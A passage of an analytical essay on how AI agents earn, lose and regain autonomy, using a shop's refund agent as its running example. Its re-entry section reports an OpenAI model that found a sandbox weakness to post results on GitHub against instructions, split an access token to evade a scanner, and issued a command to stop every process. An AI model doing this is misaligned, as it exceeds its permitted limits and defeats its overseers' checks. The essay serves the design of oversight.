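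IDC would have the agent help make the case for its own promotion. In its example, an agent reports that it has processed 1,240 invoice exceptions in 90 days, that staff modified 15 of them (an agreement rate of 98.8%), and that it's ready to handle routine ones alone. IDC also wants the agent to disclose situations its record doesn't cover. The report is a convenient summary, but the agent's owner should take the numbers from her own systems. Zhang and Zhang warn that an agent whose own session produces the evidence for wider permissions has partial control over its privileges. They would use such evidence to decide how much of an already agreed limit the agent may use. A stronger security claim would need something the agent can't produce, such as an outside audit or a new human approval.

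Review backlogs push owners to promote agents. At an unnamed company GitLab describes, agents submitted code faster than people could review it, and engineers put the reviews off. The analyst firm IDC predicts that human review will become unworkable within two to three years, and suggests that failing to automate a task AI is ready for could become a due diligence problem. The pressure is real, but a shortage of reviewers doesn't make an agent more accurate.

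A backlog can also make the agent look better than it is. AIP discards proposals that nobody grades within seven days and says that this only causes delay. That is true if engineers grade a random selection, but busy people tend to start with the easy proposals. Suppose an agent makes 60 routine proposals, 57 of them right, and 40 complicated ones, 24 of them right. Its accuracy is 81%. If engineers grade all the routine proposals but only ten complicated ones, six of them right, its measured accuracy is 90%.

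An owner who wants her agent promoted can inflate its score without lying, by sending it easy claims until they fill the window. AWS's rule that rejected proposals limit the safety score also gives her a reason to reject fewer. The World Economic Forum makes a deployment owner answerable for the agent's results and has a separate, accountable risk owner approve any expansion of its authority. This should help, unless both report to a manager who has promised the savings. A company with many agents could test whether separate approval helps by applying the promotion rule alone to half of them, also requiring a reviewer's consent for the rest, and comparing serious errors afterwards.

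In a small shop, one person may hold both roles. In our judgement, the rule should probably make the agent eligible and the owner should approve the promotion, after a bookkeeper who gains nothing from it has graded a random sample of the agent's work. If the backlog grows in the meantime, the shop should give the agent fewer cases rather than reduce review.

### What triggers a demotion

A trigger based only on an average can miss a decline in one part of the work. In a pilot by Weber and Taneja, an AI judge scored an assistant's answers on six qualities. When live requests moved to a new topic, the mean score was 0.930, but the score for giving a clear next step was 0.770. The pilot used about 40 prompts and one body of material, so the numbers only illustrate the problem. The shop should track wrong payments and wrong refusals separately for the same reason.

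Weber and Taneja also distinguish three causes of a falling score: the agent has become worse, the person it works for has changed their methods, or the standard of evaluation has changed. If the owner has become stricter about opened packages, staff will correct the agent more often even though it is following its rules. She should still narrow its permissions for those claims, but she needs to update the rules rather than roll back the model.

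Automatic demotion works at night and doesn't depend on anyone admitting a mistake, but a person can tell a real decline from a faulty measure. A shop can use both by having a rule narrow permissions at once and a person then investigate, because a false alarm leads only to some extra reviewing. A demotion can also be smaller than a whole level. Shajari's trading agent, for example, might keep trading within a lower limit, need approval for each trade, or only make recommendations.

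A rise in the number of cases the refund agent passes to staff isn't necessarily a warning sign, because the agent may have received claims it was right not to decide. GitLab advises against treating such a rise as failure. An owner who demoted the agent for it would encourage its developers to make it ask for help less often.

### What happens to actions under way

AIP lets an agent finish an action it started before a demotion, because the system approved that action under the old level. It relies on a short time limit to contain any damage. Stopping an action halfway can also do harm. For example, if the agent has paid a refund but not yet marked the order as refunded, someone may pay the customer again.

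Queued actions can still be stopped, because they have not taken effect. Shajari gives each state of an agent's authority a version number. In his example, an order is approved under version 41 and waits in a queue. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit, creating version 42. The system rejects the waiting order and requires a new authorisation, even though nobody has edited the policy. The system has to make this check at the point where the order takes effect, or a worker further down the queue may still treat the order as approved.

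Whether an organisation should interrupt an action or let it finish depends mainly on which would do more harm. It can find out by stopping test actions at every step and recording what staff have to repair. The shop's choice is easy because it holds refunds for 24 hours. We think the default should be to lower the agent to approval-gated as soon as its accuracy falls or it makes any unauthorised payment. Every refund still on hold should then need a new approval, while payments the bank has already accepted should go through and staff should correct the records.

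### How an agent returns

AIP's automatic return suits an agent after engineers have reversed its faulty update. Weber and Taneja require the agent to meet the promotion conditions again and a person to reauthorise it. Their rule is slower, but it makes somebody ask why the agent failed.

OpenAI's experience with a model for long tasks illustrates the second approach. The model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, OpenAI found behaviour its evaluations had missed. In one test, the model was supposed to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the public benchmark it was working on told participants to submit theirs on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then submitted its results on GitHub.

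In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces, rejoined them while its program ran, and wrote explicitly that this was to avoid the scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so checking actions one at a time was a poor defence.

OpenAI withdrew access. It built new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions over longer tasks. It added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it, and gave users a better view of what the model had done. It then replayed a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited internal access and reported no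 serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

This order of events is good because the model's return depended on a changed system and a test of the original failures, rather than on elapsed time or an average. The evidence is weaker. OpenAI gives no counts, and it notes that a replay doesn't always lead the model to attempt the same action again. One of the "low-severity" actions was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop, and it had no effect only because it timed out. The account also appeared on 20 July 2026, the day OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face, so it is only somewhat reassuring that OpenAI hadn't noticed a problem.

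Going back to the previous version isn't always safe either. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* found that, after a successful upgrade, reverting could cause more regressions than the upgrade had. If the shop restores last month's agent, that agent may fail on cases that only the newer one got right, and a fraud trick discovered since then may work on both.

Organisations would need to publish how often restored agents repeat the failure that lost them their permissions to settle how strict re-entry should be. I think a recovered score shouldn't be enough for the refund agent. Someone should identify the cause of the failure, and the agent should pass repeated replays of the failed cases and close variants. It should then handle a random tenth of small refunds before it gets the rest back.

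### Whether some actions need a permanent ceiling

Zhang and Zhang have no objection to widening permissions as a record improves, provided the steps end below a limit that no record can move. At each moment, the agent's active permissions are those that appear both in the current proposal and under the ceiling:

active permissions = proposed permissions ∩ ceiling

An agent provably stays within a ceiling on its authority if four conditions hold: an outside monitor checks every consequential action, the agent can't alter the monitor, its helpers get no more authority than the ceiling allows, and no action has effects the monitor doesn't account for. The last condition is easy to violate. At PocketOS, one request to delete a storage volume also deleted the backups. Even if all four conditions hold, the proof doesn't show that the owner would want every action the ceiling allows.

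The best argument for capping the permissions an agent can earn through its record is that a good record is evidence of competence but not of resistance to attack. An agent that has decided a thousand honest claims correctly may still obey the first well-made instruction an attacker plants. A good record also can't rule out very rare, very severe failures. *Intelligent AI Delegation* therefore limits standing permissions based on reputation to routine, low-stakes tasks that are easy to reverse.

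However, a ceiling set too low keeps interrupting useful work, as Zhang and Zhang concede. Sending every case to a person may not even be safer, since approvers in Anthropic's experiment let many dangerous commands through. Removing a permission altogether doesn't depend on an approver catching the dangerous command.

A person can still change a "permanent" ceiling. AIP lets an administrator raise it after reviewing the agent's history, and Zhang and Zhang let the user issue a new grant. In both, the agent's score alone cannot raise the limit. This seems right, because the owner's tolerance for loss can change and the shop may later add a backup that makes an action reversible. Comparing the value of the refused work with the losses prevented would show whether a particular ceiling was too low, but for very rare disasters the owner will never have enough cases to make that comparison.

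In the shop, the agent should never be able to delete order data, export customer records, or change its own limits and logs. Refunds above $500 should need approval unless the owner sets a new limit herself. The exact limit is a judgement about how much she can afford to lose.

### Delegation and fleets that share a model

When one agent asks another to act, AWS gives the action the lowest tier in the chain. If a Trusted agent asks a Supervised one to pay a refund, the payment counts as Supervised. This stops a new agent from gaining the autonomy of a higher-tier one. But adding one helper on probation makes the whole chain read-only, so developers may be tempted to describe the helper as a tool rather than an agent.

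The lowest tier limits autonomy but doesn't determine which permissions apply, so an owner can also use the World Economic Forum's rule of shared permissions to limit authority. For example, if the shop's Reader and Actuator were both Trusted, a refund that the Reader requests would count as Trusted, but the shared permissions rule would block it.

Neither rule limits how much authority the first agent passes on. Zhang and Zhang argue that an agent allowed to create a helper should give it only the authority its subtask requires, not everything the parent holds. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests requiring a separate permission to grant permissions. An agent that can do a task but can't judge whether another agent is trustworthy would have to consult an outside verifier before granting that agent permissions.

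Delegation also makes it harder to decide which agent's record a mistake belongs on. If the Reader passes on the wrong amount and the Actuator pays it, the Actuator has done its job correctly. The World Economic Forum authorises the agents in such a deployment as a single system, because agents that are sound individually can break policy together. By the same reasoning, the chain should have its own record, and replacing the Reader should count as a change to the chain.

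If a fleet has 20 copies of the refund agent with the same model, instructions and tools, their results can reasonably count together towards the rate of ordinary mistakes. But the copies shouldn't be treated as independent, because a shared weakness could make them all fail at once. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of a serious failure on a given day. If the failures were independent, the chance of all 20 failing on the same day would be negligible. If they all came from one shared weakness, it would be 1%.

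The World Economic Forum warns that a weakness in a shared model, software framework or tool can spread through all of an organisation's agents at once, but gives no measurements. Researchers could measure this risk by planting the same instructions in agents built on the same model and in agents built on different models, then comparing how often each group fails together. Buying agents from two vendors offers little protection if both vendors use the same model.

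In our judgement, the shop should by default apply both delegation rules and keep a single daily cap on the refund account. A new version should run on one copy before the other 19 get it. If any copy makes a serious mistake, every copy that shares the suspected component should go back to needing approval until someone finds the cause.
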